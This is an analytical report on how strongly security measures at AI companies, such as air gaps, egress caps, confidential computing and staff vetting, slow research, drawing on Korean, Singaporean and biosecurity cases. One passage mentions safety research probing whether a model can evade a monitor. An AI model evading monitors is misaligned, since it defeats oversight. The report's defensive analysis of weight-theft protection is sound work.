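Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If that is right, an isolation rule that kept Anthropic's models out of its own research would threaten the core of its business plan, and a rule that let the models work inside the isolated network would be far easier for the company to accept. Money looks like a smaller obstacle than lost time for now, because Anthropic could afford a great deal of security engineering but could not recover a missed year by spending more. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, though he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing.

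### Observers who want stronger security

Some observers outside the large AI companies think the companies plan far too little security but, like the companies, expect strong security to slow development. One such assessment describes SL5 as a heavy burden, mainly because it would slow development, and estimates that a company would need at least a couple of years to prepare for it. The assessment is based on impressions from conversations with people who work in security and gives no measurements. It recommends that companies prepare early so that they can start operating at SL5 when they need to.

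An AI safety researcher who makes a similar case describes what the working day might look like. Staff would wait for approval before running certain experiments or using certain tools, and sometimes for someone to unlock a workspace that a security system had frozen by mistake. They might not be able to take large results out of the protected network, in case the data revealed something about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. The company would also have to replace much of the outside software its researchers rely on, some of which a single volunteer may maintain. Its replacements would take time to write and may contain more undiscovered flaws, because fewer people would have used them.

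System logs could record the waits and the refused exports. It is much harder to estimate the value of conversations that researchers never had, or the morale lost when security systems keep interrupting people.

The same researcher expects strict security to hurt safety research even more than capabilities research. Much of the safety work at AI companies involves probing the most capable model available, for example to see how it responds to new training or whether it can evade a monitor. That work needs wide access to the weights the company most wants to protect. A lot of capabilities research uses small models, so a company that guarded only its largest ones could slow its safety teams far more than its other researchers. Giving safety staff priority for access could reduce the harm.

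### Grading the claims

The grades below cover only the evidence for the size of the slowdown. Some claims have good evidence on other points, such as whether a security level is feasible.

| Claim | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against state attackers within about two years would take a pause, potentially of years (Karnofsky) | Knowledge of Anthropic's planning, and RAND on the feasibility of SL5 | Expert judgement |
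| The strongest protection is incompatible with fast development (Karnofsky) | The measures on RAND's list | Expert judgement |
| ASL-3 came at reasonable costs (Anthropic) | No figure or method | Bare assertion |
| Theft safeguards delayed pre-training by more than a month (EconoTimes, from the prospectus) | A past event at the company | Measured, for the start of pre-training only |
| Safety measures may slow progress against competitors (same source) | A general warning to investors | Bare assertion |
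| No company can slow down alone (Semafor, on two chief executives) | An argument about competition | Bare assertion |
| SL5 would be very costly because it slows development (outside observers) | Conversations with security staff | Expert judgement |

The table leaves out the clauses in the companies' frameworks because they make no claim about the size of a slowdown.

### How far to trust unmeasured judgement

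The best reason to trust these judgements is that people with opposing interests share them. Companies that want to avoid a security rule may exaggerate how much it would slow them down, but people campaigning for the rule also say that SL5 would slow development substantially, even though they have an incentive to understate the effect. Bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. The experts may still all be mistaken, particularly if they have been talking to the same few security specialists.

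Estimates of large effects can also be useful without being precise. Developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI tools by about 40 percentage points, so staff opinion is almost no help in telling a 5% overhead from a 15% one. But if Karnofsky expected a three-year pause and overestimated its length by a factor of two, the pause would still last 18 months, and Anthropic would probably make the same decision.

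The error could be much larger than that. METR's developers were judging work they had just done with tools they had just used, whereas people at AI companies are judging SL5 without having developed a frontier model under it. Their experience with ASL-3 is less helpful because that standard does not cover the most capable attackers. Engineers who have spent years on classified networks know more about working under rules like SL5's but usually less about training AI models.

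Companies also have a clear motive to overstate the slowdown. Karnofsky reports that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly hurting the industry's progress, and he thinks they find it much easier to require what developers already do. A company that persuades policymakers that a measure would delay development by years can therefore expect to avoid it, and outsiders see too little of the company's security work to challenge the claim.

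Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think it made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund also call this incentive perverse. The same pressure could distort estimates of delay without anyone being dishonest. An estimate that SL4 would delay the next model by only six months would have weakened the case for dropping the promise, so colleagues would probably have examined it more closely than a longer estimate.

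Anthropic can answer that it recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with third parties deciding whether each developer's safety case is adequate. Exaggerating the burden would not help it escape a rule that applied to everyone. This is a fair reply, but a company can support a universal rule in principle and still prefer that it never be adopted. Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real and largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they think the company is doing less to obtain stronger regulation than its own argument implies it should.

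A company may also understate the slowdown when it addresses investors and customers, because they want to hear that safeguards are manageable. Caution can also help sales. After Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos in April 2026, one outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well" with chief security officers. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but suspected that the company limited access partly because it was short of resources. If he is right, some of the delay to wider release would have happened without any safety concern, and an evaluator should not count that part as slowdown caused by safety.

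None of the claims in the table is based on measuring how much staff produce under security controls. OpenAI's figure of 20% for monitoring is a share of computing power, and Anthropic's figure of one month is a delay to one stage of one project. Anthropic could provide some of the missing evidence because it has worked under ASL-3 since May 2025, and its records should show how long experiments took from request to result before and after each control was introduced. Better models arrived over the same period, which would hide some of the controls' effect. The time staff spent waiting for approvals would be easier to isolate, and publishing it would quantify at least part of what "reasonable costs" means.

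## Cutting off networks and limiting what leaves them

Some organisations outside the AI industry have used isolated networks for years. South Korea made its financial firms separate their networks after cyberattacks in 2013, and Singapore took its civil servants' work computers off the internet in 2017. Both cases show which tasks isolation slows, but neither provides a reliable figure for how much time people lose, so a company considering an air gap has to estimate the delay from the tasks its own staff do.

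### A developer's day behind an air gap

A developer with an internet connection downloads files all day, mostly without noticing. Suppose a researcher wants to try a new tool for cleaning training data. On a connected computer, one command downloads the tool and every package it depends on from a public repository in under a minute. Behind an air gap, the command fails. The researcher has to download the files on a second, connected computer, scan them for malware and have them carried to the isolated one. If the tool depends on 30 other packages and the researcher brings 29, the installation fails again and the researcher has to repeat the process.

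Companies can avoid most of this with a mirror, an internal copy of the public repository that security staff refresh nightly or weekly. Common packages then install as fast as before, and researchers wait only for software that is very new or missing from the mirror. A mirror takes work to set up and gives attackers an obvious target. In the 2013 attacks on South Korean firms, malware disguised as software updates reached internal computers through the firms' own update systems, according to *금융권 망분리 현황과 망분리 정책 개선에 대한 고찰* (박, 정 and 이, 2016).

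Looking up documentation causes smaller but more frequent delays. When a program crashes, a developer normally pastes the error message into a search engine. Behind an air gap, the developer has to retype the message on a separate computer with internet access, find an answer, and retype that on the isolated one. Internal copies of manuals help with well-known software, but less with the newest tools, which may be explained only in a recent forum post.

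Files that have to cross the gap go through an approval point. In South Korean fintech firms, developers needed approval each time they brought source code in or took it out, as Song, in *Assemblyman Yoon Kwan-seok*, reported in 2021. A typical transfer has four steps: the developer uploads the file to a transfer server and gives a reason, software scans it, another person approves it, and the developer collects it on the other side. The time this takes out of a working day is roughly

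share of the day lost = n × (h + f × w) ÷ 480

where n is the number of transfers a person makes each day, h is the minutes spent handling each one, w is the minutes spent waiting for approval, f is the fraction of the wait that the person can't use for other work, and 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. Six transfers a day, with three minutes of handling and a 20-minute wait of which a quarter is wasted, cost 48 minutes, or 10% of the day. If approvers answered within five minutes, the loss would fall to about 5%. The speed of the approvers therefore matters about as much as the existence of the gap.

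Cloud tools are harder to replace, because the software runs on the supplier's servers and there is nothing to copy across. A company that loses its usual services for sharing documents, hosting code and tracking experiments has to find versions it can run itself, or do without. The same applies to AI assistants, and losing them has quickly become more serious as they have taken on more of the work. A bank behind an air gap loses access to the best models, but a frontier AI developer can run its own model there if its security rules allow it, and so avoid what may be the largest single loss.

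### South Korea's separation rule

Cyberattacks on 20 March 2013 paralysed the networks of major South Korean broadcasters and financial firms. Song reports that a later analysis found the damage was so severe because internal networks were not separated from the internet. The financial regulator then required this separation across the financial sector.

Under the rule described in *Rationalization of Network Segregation for Continuity of Financial Services Following COVID-19* (Choi and Kwak, 2021), firms had to block their internal business systems from the internet. For most office staff, a firm could do this "logically", by running two separate environments on one computer. But the computers that staff used to develop, operate or secure the systems in the server room had to be physically separate. The strictest requirement therefore applied to developers, who depend most on material from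 the internet.

*A Study On Operation for DevOps Using Zero Trust* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes fintech developers who worked on three networks. They used a business network to talk to colleagues from other departments, a virtual desktop to reach email and open-source code, and a closed network to write and release software. Both papers conclude that separating networks reduced developers' productivity, but neither measured it.

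### The claim that productivity fell by half

Sung's *Urgent Need to Ease Network Separation Regulations* reports that in June 2021, South Korea's fintech association put the extra cost of the network separation rule at 500 million won (about $450,000 at the time) for a start-up of about 25 people. The association also put work productivity under the rule at below 50%.

The association represented the firms that had to comply, and it was asking for an exemption for development and testing. Regulators had just fined two large fintech companies for breaking the rule, Toss 37.2 million won and Kakao Pay 69.6 million won. Ryu Young-jun, who then chaired the association and ran Kakao Pay, called that November for the rule's abolition, as Asia Economy's *Ryu Young-jun* reported. The association therefore had a strong reason to publish a high figure, though that doesn't make the figure false.

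Sung's report doesn't explain how the association arrived at either number. It gives no sample of firms, definition of productivity or date for the comparison, and it doesn't specify whether the 500 million won is a one-time or yearly cost.

The figure of 500 million won is plausible as a one-time expense. It comes to 20 million won per employee, which would have to cover a second computer for each person, extra servers and firewalls, software licences and a file-transfer system. Much of that equipment costs nearly as much for 25 people as for 100, so small firms pay more per head. Han and colleagues cite a newspaper story with the same figure in its headline when they discuss firms' initial investment, but this repeats the number without adding evidence for it.

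The productivity figure is much harder to believe as an average for a whole firm. By the formula above, a developer who wastes all of each 20-minute wait would have to make more than ten transfers a day to lose half the day. A developer who uses three quarters of each wait for other work would have to make 30. A few developers may have had weeks like that, particularly when setting up a new project, but the other people in a 25-person firm, such as its accountants and sales staff, would not have.

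The two figures are also hard to reconcile. A 25-person firm whose productivity halved would need another 25 people to do the same work. If each employee costs 60 million won a year, the extra staff would cost 1.5 billion won a year, three times the figure in the headline. The association's claim that productivity halved also has the least support.

Other sources agree on the direction of the effect. According to Han and colleagues, a 2022 survey found that the rule contributed to developers leaving fintech firms. Hyunkyung Kim, a law and policy professor, wrote in Asia Economy's *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality* that many developers were reluctant to join the sector because even those who never touched customer data struggled to get open-source code. Trouble hiring could slow a firm for years, and a count of hours lost to file transfers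 would not include that delay.

Access Partnership's *The Network Separation Rule in South Korea* (2024), a cloud-industry association's report, adds that firms had to commission their own software because standard products didn't work on separated networks. It also estimates that digital transformation could be worth 281 trillion won a year to the entire South Korean economy by 2030. This figure is not the cost of the rule, since firms could gain much of that value with the rule in place.

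In 2020 the South Korean bank KakaoBank obtained an exemption to run a financial technology research institute outside the network separation rule, according to Kim's *Thanks to the Special Case for Network Separation*. The bank then had some developers working under the rule and others outside it, with similar tools. Regulators could have learned far more about the rule's effect by comparing the two groups before and after the institute opened than they did from the association's figure.

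### From research exemptions to AI for defence

The regulator loosened the rule in small steps. It created a list of exceptions within a few years of introducing the rule, after firms complained that they couldn't carry out important tasks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it allowed remote access as an emergency measure. Parliament failed to pass a broader reform in 2021, and in April 2022 the regulator announced its own plan in *FSC Introduces Improvements to Cloud Computing and Network Separation Rules* (Financial Services Commission, 2022).

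From 1 January 2023, an exemption covered research and development in cloud environments that handled no personal identification or credit data. Han and colleagues point out that this moved the bottleneck to the transfer between networks. Developers could now write software in a connected environment, but they still had to copy the finished product to the closed network before customers could use it. This was in some ways more complicated than the old arrangement. An AI company that isolated only its most valuable systems would face the same problem wherever work moved between the open and closed sides.

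In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission went further with a roadmap that let firms apply to use generative AI, which most suppliers offer only over the internet, and widened the range of cloud software they could use. The commission wrote in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) that physical separation of networks and limits on using customers' credit data had acted as barriers to research and development. Asia Economy explained that firms could decide how far a research network should extend, subject to approval by an internal security committee.

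The regulator's view deserves more weight than the association's, because the regulator wrote the rule and had little reason to exaggerate its harm. That view is still expert judgement, since the roadmap gives no figure for lost output. The roadmap is mostly about things firms could not use, such as cloud software, AI services and customer data, and hardly mentions time spent moving files. After ten years, going without these things seems to have harmed firms more than the time spent moving files.

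By January 2026, 32 firms had used 85 cloud programs under temporary permits, and the regulator considered that record good enough for a standing exemption from the network separation rule. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) lists the conditions. The Financial Security Institute, the sector's security body, screens each program in advance. Firms must control which devices can connect, monitor how important information moves, encrypt the network and review the arrangement every six months. The exemption came into force on 20 April, according to *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용*, a note by the law firm Kim & Chang.

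These replacement controls also cost money, so an estimate of an air gap's cost should subtract what they cost. In June 2026 the head of the Financial Security Institute argued in Asia Economy's *Security Investment Determines Financial Digital Competitiveness* that financial firms should raise security spending to 13–14% of their IT budgets.

Anthropic's model Mythos had raised fears that advanced AI would make attacks much easier, and firms with separated networks couldn't use comparable models to search their own systems for weaknesses. In its latest step, in May 2026, the regulator let these firms apply for one-year permission to use outside AI and cloud security tools for defence (Financial Services Commission, *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). Only 49 firms qualified, each with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff, and they had to report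 what they found to the government.

In September the Financial Services Commission lowered the thresholds, which made 75 firms eligible, and planned to select 15 of them (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). It is also considering lifting the rule permanently for some firms. The change would provide good evidence about speed if the firms recorded their output before and after it, but in its announcements the regulator asks them to report only on security.

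### Singapore's civil service and Google's desktops

Singapore's government applied a similar measure to office work. In June 2016 a leaked memo revealed that it would cut internet access from about 100,000 work computers used by civil servants, starting the following May. Officials would have separate internet terminals and could use their own phones. *Singapore's Internet cutoff (and the resounding silence from the industry)* (Cher, 2016) reports that the government gave agencies a year to adjust and find alternatives. It also quotes Darren Rushworth, who ran the software company SAP in Singapore and expected the effect to depend on the role. He thought that people who didn't need the web might even become more productive.

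About a year after the change, Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* collected pseudonymous accounts from civil servants. One, whose department had two internet terminals for 20 people, walked to another desk several times a day to download attachments. Another emailed himself spreadsheet formulas he had found online, and often paid for mobile data to look things up on his phone because that was quicker than waiting for a shared laptop. A third, whose department had worked this way for years, thought the inconvenience was worth it.

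These anecdotes come from a handful of people who agreed to talk, and nobody timed anything, but they contain enough detail for a rough calculation. If each of the 20 people needs a terminal four times a day for an average of ten minutes, the visits alone take each person 40 minutes, or 8% of an eight-hour day, and the two terminals are busy 83% of the time. In a standard queueing model where visits arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is then about 23 minutes per visit. With four terminals, it drops to less than half a minute.

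Most of the frustration in that office may therefore have come from a shortage of terminals, which the department could have fixed for a few thousand dollars. The same calculation applies to approvals in an AI company. If an approver is busy 83% of the time, the researchers waiting in the queue cost much more than a second approver would, even though having only one looks efficient on a budget. Rice Media reports that the government did give staff in most offices a tablet or second laptop, though people still lost time moving material between devices.

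Workarounds make the slowdown harder to measure. A civil servant who reads a website on a personal phone loses little time, so an evaluator would record a small overhead. If the same person photographs the screen to get text out, the government also loses much of the protection. Kim makes a related point about South Korea, where attackers got into the systems of the state nuclear company in 2014 and the defence ministry in 2016 despite separated networks.

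Singapore kept the policy and extended it. In 2018 attackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, the country's largest group of public hospitals, which had not separated its computers from the internet. The government concluded that SingHealth should have done so, and cut off internet access across public healthcare. It then planned to test a less disruptive alternative for hospital staff: virtual browsers, which run on a remote server and send the user only a picture of the page.

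Google tried a narrower version in 2023. In July, CNBC reported that the company had chosen more than 2,500 employees for a pilot that removed internet access from their desktop computers. The computers could still reach Google's internal tools and its own web services, such as Gmail and Drive. After feedback from staff, Google let people opt out and invited volunteers instead.

CNBC reported on the pilot as it began, so its story contains no results. Any results would probably have understated the slowdown for the whole company, because the employees who rely most on the internet could opt out, much like the developers who held back tasks from METR's second trial. Google is also unusually easy to cut off from the internet because it makes its own email, documents, code storage and AI. A frontier AI developer would share some of that advantage, but a smaller one would have to replace far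 more.

### Capping what leaves the network

An egress limit is much less disruptive than an air gap because it relies on the weights being so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in under half an hour over an ordinary fast connection of ten gigabits a second. If only one gigabyte could leave the network each day, copying it would take about five and a half years, by which time the model would be worth little.

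| Daily cap | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time if the thief compresses it to 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 50 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 days | 5 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2 days | 12 hours |

The last column matters because a thief can store each parameter less precisely and still have a useful model. At that lower precision, a cap of 100 gigabytes a day gives security staff only five days to notice the theft. In practice the thief would have to go more slowly, because legitimate work uses part of the cap and a sudden jump in traffic would raise an alarm. If staff normally use 70% of a one-gigabyte daily cap, a thief limited to the remainder would need about 18 years to take the full weights.

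Most of what researchers send out is tiny by comparison. A thousand-line code file takes up about 40 kilobytes and a chart perhaps 200. If 100 researchers share a cap of one gigabyte a day, each can send ten megabytes, enough for 250 such files or 50 charts. The cap doesn't apply to incoming data, so researchers can still download packages, papers and datasets at full speed, although a company worried about tampering would check those as well.

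Some legitimate exports would exceed the limit. A small experimental model with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes, which is two days of the whole team's allowance. A set of 100,000 transcripts from AI agents, at 50 kilobytes each, takes up five gigabytes. A company can handle such cases by keeping the analysis inside the network or by approving occasional large exports.

Customer traffic is far larger. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 400 gigabytes of text a day, so in five days it sends out as much data as the weights contain. Copies of the model that serve customers therefore need their own network and safeguards, such as checks that the outgoing data is the model's answers. RAND's experts may disagree about how much a cap would hinder legitimate work partly because some are considering a cap on a research network and others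 a cap on everything the company sends out.

Egress limits also don't protect research ideas. A ten-page description of a new training method is about 30 kilobytes, so a cap of one gigabyte per day would allow more than 30,000 such descriptions out daily. Nor do the limits stop an employee from carrying out a drive, unless the company also controls the hardware.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. To set them up, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. In its longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic called the limits a step toward keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it said it might eventually have to do.

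The report puts security and related roles at 5.2% of employees. This is a rough upper bound on the security staff who worked on the egress limits, because the same people ran the entire security programme and the limits were one of more than 100 new controls. The figure leaves out engineers elsewhere in the company who had to change their systems to stay under the limits. The report also says that new code review rules did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it does not say whether the egress limits did.

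Karnofsky considers the egress limits a pretty good bet and a reasonable use of effort, though he accepts that others might disagree. His main worry is that Anthropic's focus on a few prominent measures, especially these limits, may have drawn effort away from dull, general improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He also thinks Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading of its own standard without the limits. His wider argument about security appears under "What AI companies say the slowdown is, and on what evidence".

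He doesn't mention any slowdown in research. That is weak evidence that the limits caused little, because he was writing at length about how the old policy had made work harder and had good reason to mention one. However, he was judging early limits, and a much lower cap could affect more kinds of work. Anthropic could use its logs to measure how often staff reach the limit and how long they then wait.

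### Encrypted computation on AI chips

Isolating a network doesn't protect the weights from someone who controls a server inside it, because an administrator can normally read whatever the server's chips are processing. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps weights and data in a protected area and encrypts whatever travels between that area and the rest of the machine.

The slowdown is unusually easy to measure, because an engineer can run the same job with the protection on and then off. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues did this with language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips. The protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and the slowdown almost vanished for larger models and longer texts. Calculations inside the chip ran at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way in and out. Larger models spend more time calculating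 for each piece of data they move, so encryption slows them less.

Protection can slow training far more when it runs across several chips, because the chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt and check every exchange. In 2025 Jonghyun Lee and colleagues trained models on four protected chips and found that each training step took about eight times as long on average as it did without protection, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips, which can encrypt the links between chips in hardware, run at almost the same speed with protection on.

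The measured figures are better evidence than anything in the South Korean or Singaporean cases, but they apply to particular chips and jobs. In the 40-week project described earlier, a 7% overhead on four weeks of reinforcement learning would add about two days. An eightfold slowdown of ten weeks of pre-training would add 70 weeks, which no company would accept. A developer can find out which figure is closer to its situation by testing a short training run on its own chips before committing.

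### The AI work that isolation would hurt most

The table ranks the stages of AI development from least to most affected by a full air gap, based on what each stage needs from the internet. Nobody has tested this ranking.

| Work | What it needs from outside | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training runs | Almost nothing once the data has arrived | None needed |
| Collecting training data | Very large downloads | Collect it outside and move it in one direction only |
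| Small experiments | New packages, papers and public models | A mirror, or a connected network for work that uses no secrets |
| Writing code with AI | A strong model | The company's own model, running inside |
| Training and testing agents that use the web | Live websites and online services | Stored or imitation websites |
| Work with contractors, outside testers and customers | Constant exchange in both directions | A separate copy of the model on another network |

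A pre-training run is the most valuable thing to protect and among the easiest to isolate, because its data is fixed before it begins and the staff who monitor it need little more than charts and logs. Small experiments are less valuable individually, but they take up most of the research staff's time, and an air gap slows them more. A company can therefore avoid much of the slowdown by isolating its large models and leaving early experiments on a connected network, though some research ideas will be less well protected.

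For coding, a company that runs its best model inside the air gap loses only outside assistants and its own agents' ability to look things up online. Smaller developers would lose more, because many of them write code with a stronger company's model and could bring only open models inside.

Agents that use the web are the hardest to develop without internet access. They learn by visiting sites, filling in forms and running into the faults of real services, and a stored copy of a website can't respond in all the ways the original does. Engineers can build imitations, but each takes effort, and the agent may learn habits that fail on the real internet. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its evaluations and OpenAI isolated research workloads in 2026. Both events are covered under "Adding security early or stopping work to add it later".

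An air gap would rule out remote work with people outside the company. Contractors who write or grade training examples would need vetting and a place inside the secure building. External testers would have to travel there or test a copy of the model kept somewhere less secure. The company would also need a data centre where no one else's machines share the network. Developers that rent computing from cloud providers would have to negotiate for one or build one before the air gap could start.

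## Vetting staff, dividing information and watching insiders

An air gap offers little protection against staff who can use the isolated systems, so organisations vet their staff, limit what each person knows, monitor how they use their access, and require two people to approve sensitive actions. These controls slow work by very different amounts. A government security clearance can keep a new researcher away from sensitive work for eight months, while a colleague usually approves a code change within a day.

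### The wait for a security clearance

Vetting slows a company mainly by delaying its new staff. An ordinary private check of someone's criminal record and past employers takes days or weeks. A US government clearance takes much longer because investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, health and past homes. A company can get clearances for its staff only if it has a government sponsor with classified work for them to do.

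Government contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. Opening the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The Top Secret decision took longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the wait.

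Other official figures look much better because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret, but that figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest 10% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives a figure of 227 days for late 2025 that also leaves out the slowest cases, so the rise to 243 days doesn't show that waits grew by 16 days. Averages for the whole government include large numbers of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to how long engineers at a private company wait.

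The data are also unreliable. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had changed one quarter's Secret average from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a government audit that found 86% of agencies' vetting times inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20%. An evaluator should therefore treat the measured figure of 243 days as "about eight months".

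The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, because their agency makes a preliminary one from forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate, and starting work doesn't necessarily give someone access to classified information. The government wants most preliminary decisions for high-risk posts to take 45 days by the end of fiscal 2028.

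The number of new staff waiting at any time is the number hired per year multiplied by the wait in years. A company that hires 300 researchers a year would have about 200 of them waiting for a Top Secret clearance, or 37 if it could give them access after 45 days. If people are half as useful while they wait, the company loses the work of 100 researchers to the longer delay. The loss grows with the rate of hiring, so a fast-growing AI company loses more than a defence contractor of the same size with a stable workforce.

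In the 40-week project described earlier, a researcher hired on the first day would get access in week 35, after the experiments and pre-training had finished. Existing staff are less of a problem because they can keep working while the company vets them. The company could also hire people who already have clearances. Within the Department of War, moving a clearance to a new employer takes about two days. But few people with clearances have trained a frontier model.

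### Vetting in pathogen laboratories

Biologists have more experience of combining strict vetting with open-ended research. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States passed laws restricting who could work with "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could make effective weapons. Staff need an FBI security check, and some institutions add much more vetting of their own. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) found that medical and behavioural screening at the highest-containment laboratories took one to two months or longer, and that background investigations took three to 24 months.

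In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, an Ebola researcher at a US Army laboratory, said she got access to the highest-containment laboratory in about a month when she arrived in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the lower-containment laboratory where they trained. Her employer had added its own rules to the federal ones, so the laws caused only some of that increase.

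For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked researchers, safety officers and companies how the rules had affected them. The FBI check took one to a few months for US citizens and could take much longer for foreign nationals, whose records are harder to obtain. Until it was finished, a cleared colleague had to escort the new person everywhere near the pathogens, so the wait took up both people's time. Laboratories had still managed to hire skilled people, but some had stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay salaries during the wait, and several had cut back or ended programmes for visiting scientists.

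Universities reduced the burden by rearranging their laboratories so that fewer people needed access. Many public health laboratories couldn't do this because their staff shared open rooms and equipment. They would have had to vet nearly everyone, at a cost that could exceed $2,000 per person for the most dangerous pathogens, and several gave up the work instead. An AI company whose researchers all share one codebase and one computing cluster has the same problem. It could vet fewer people if it separated its most sensitive work first.

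Berger and colleagues show how vetting slows a laboratory, but they talked to a limited number of people and didn't try to measure how much research was lost.

### The fall in papers per dollar

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of the US pathogen laws. The researchers compared work on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out papers that the rules didn't affect, such as reviews. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which commonly causes hospital infections but wasn't covered by the laws. They counted papers, authors, newcomers to the field and collaborations between institutions, and divided the number of papers by the research money awarded.

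Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the results per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Papers before 2002 | Papers after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

At the same time, the total number of papers on the regulated pathogens rose markedly, because funding grew faster than the cost per paper. New scientists entered the field, although many didn't stay. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that, contrary to some predictions, scientists did not leave in large numbers and no small group of institutions came to control access to the work.

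Papers per dollar also fell 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*, so something other than the security laws was raising costs. Dividing the falls for anthrax and Ebola by 1.5 leaves a 3.7-fold fall for anthrax and a 1.5-fold fall for Ebola. These would be the effects of the laws if nothing else had changed specifically for the regulated pathogens, but their funding changed enormously.

### Whether the laws or the money caused the fall

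The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) is a major funder of this research. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) reports that its biodefense spending rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004, while its other spending rose by 27%. Growth that fast would reduce the number of papers per dollar even if laboratories stayed as productive, because papers come out years after the funding. If they took two years, the papers published in 2004 would come from the $187 million spent in 2002, and dividing them by the 2004 budget would make research look more than eight times as expensive as it was. Averaging over several years reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

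Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes an extreme case. Nancy Connell won $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, then waited nearly three years for the bacterial strain she needed. During that time, her grant would have counted as spending but would not have produced the planned results. Security rules can therefore cause part of the lag between funding and papers.

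NIAID also changed how it spent its biodefense budget. In 2001 it funded 95 biodefense research projects, or 2.3 per million dollars of that budget. By 2004 it funded 741, or fewer than 0.5 per million. Projects per dollar fell 4.9-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the rest of its research. The average biodefense project grant had grown from about $284,000 to $644,000, and a much larger share of the budget went to things other than project grants. If each project produced as many papers as before, the fall in projects per dollar alone would cut papers per dollar by nearly as much as Dias and colleagues found for anthrax.

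This calculation is a rough estimate with weak points. NIAID's biodefense budget covered more than 50 organisms, and other agencies also funded anthrax research. If Dias and colleagues counted mainly project grants, only the growth in grant size matters, and that would explain a 2.3-fold fall. Some grants may also have grown because the laws made laboratories pay for guards, cameras and paperwork.

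The figures from before 2002 may also be too high. NIAID says its general microbiology budget used to pay for studies of anthrax and plague. If the count left out some of that money but included the resulting papers, early anthrax research would look cheaper than it was. NIAID also warns that searching grant summaries for a disease's name finds many projects that don't study the organism.

The researchers blamed the rules. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that everyone she spoke to complained about the paperwork, and some said it made their work take twice as long. A doubling is consistent with the numbers above, but these people were estimating how fast they would have worked without the rules, and METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge this kind of comparison. Morse concludes that the security rules alone can't explain the fall, citing the rising cost of animal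 studies and the growing share of salaries that universities charged to grants.

The surge in funding probably explains most of the fall for anthrax. The laws almost certainly slowed some work, perhaps by a lot in laboratories with the most paperwork, but the study can't separate that slowdown from the effect of the extra funding. A better test would compare projects on virulent strains with projects of the same age and funding on harmless vaccine strains of the same bacterium.

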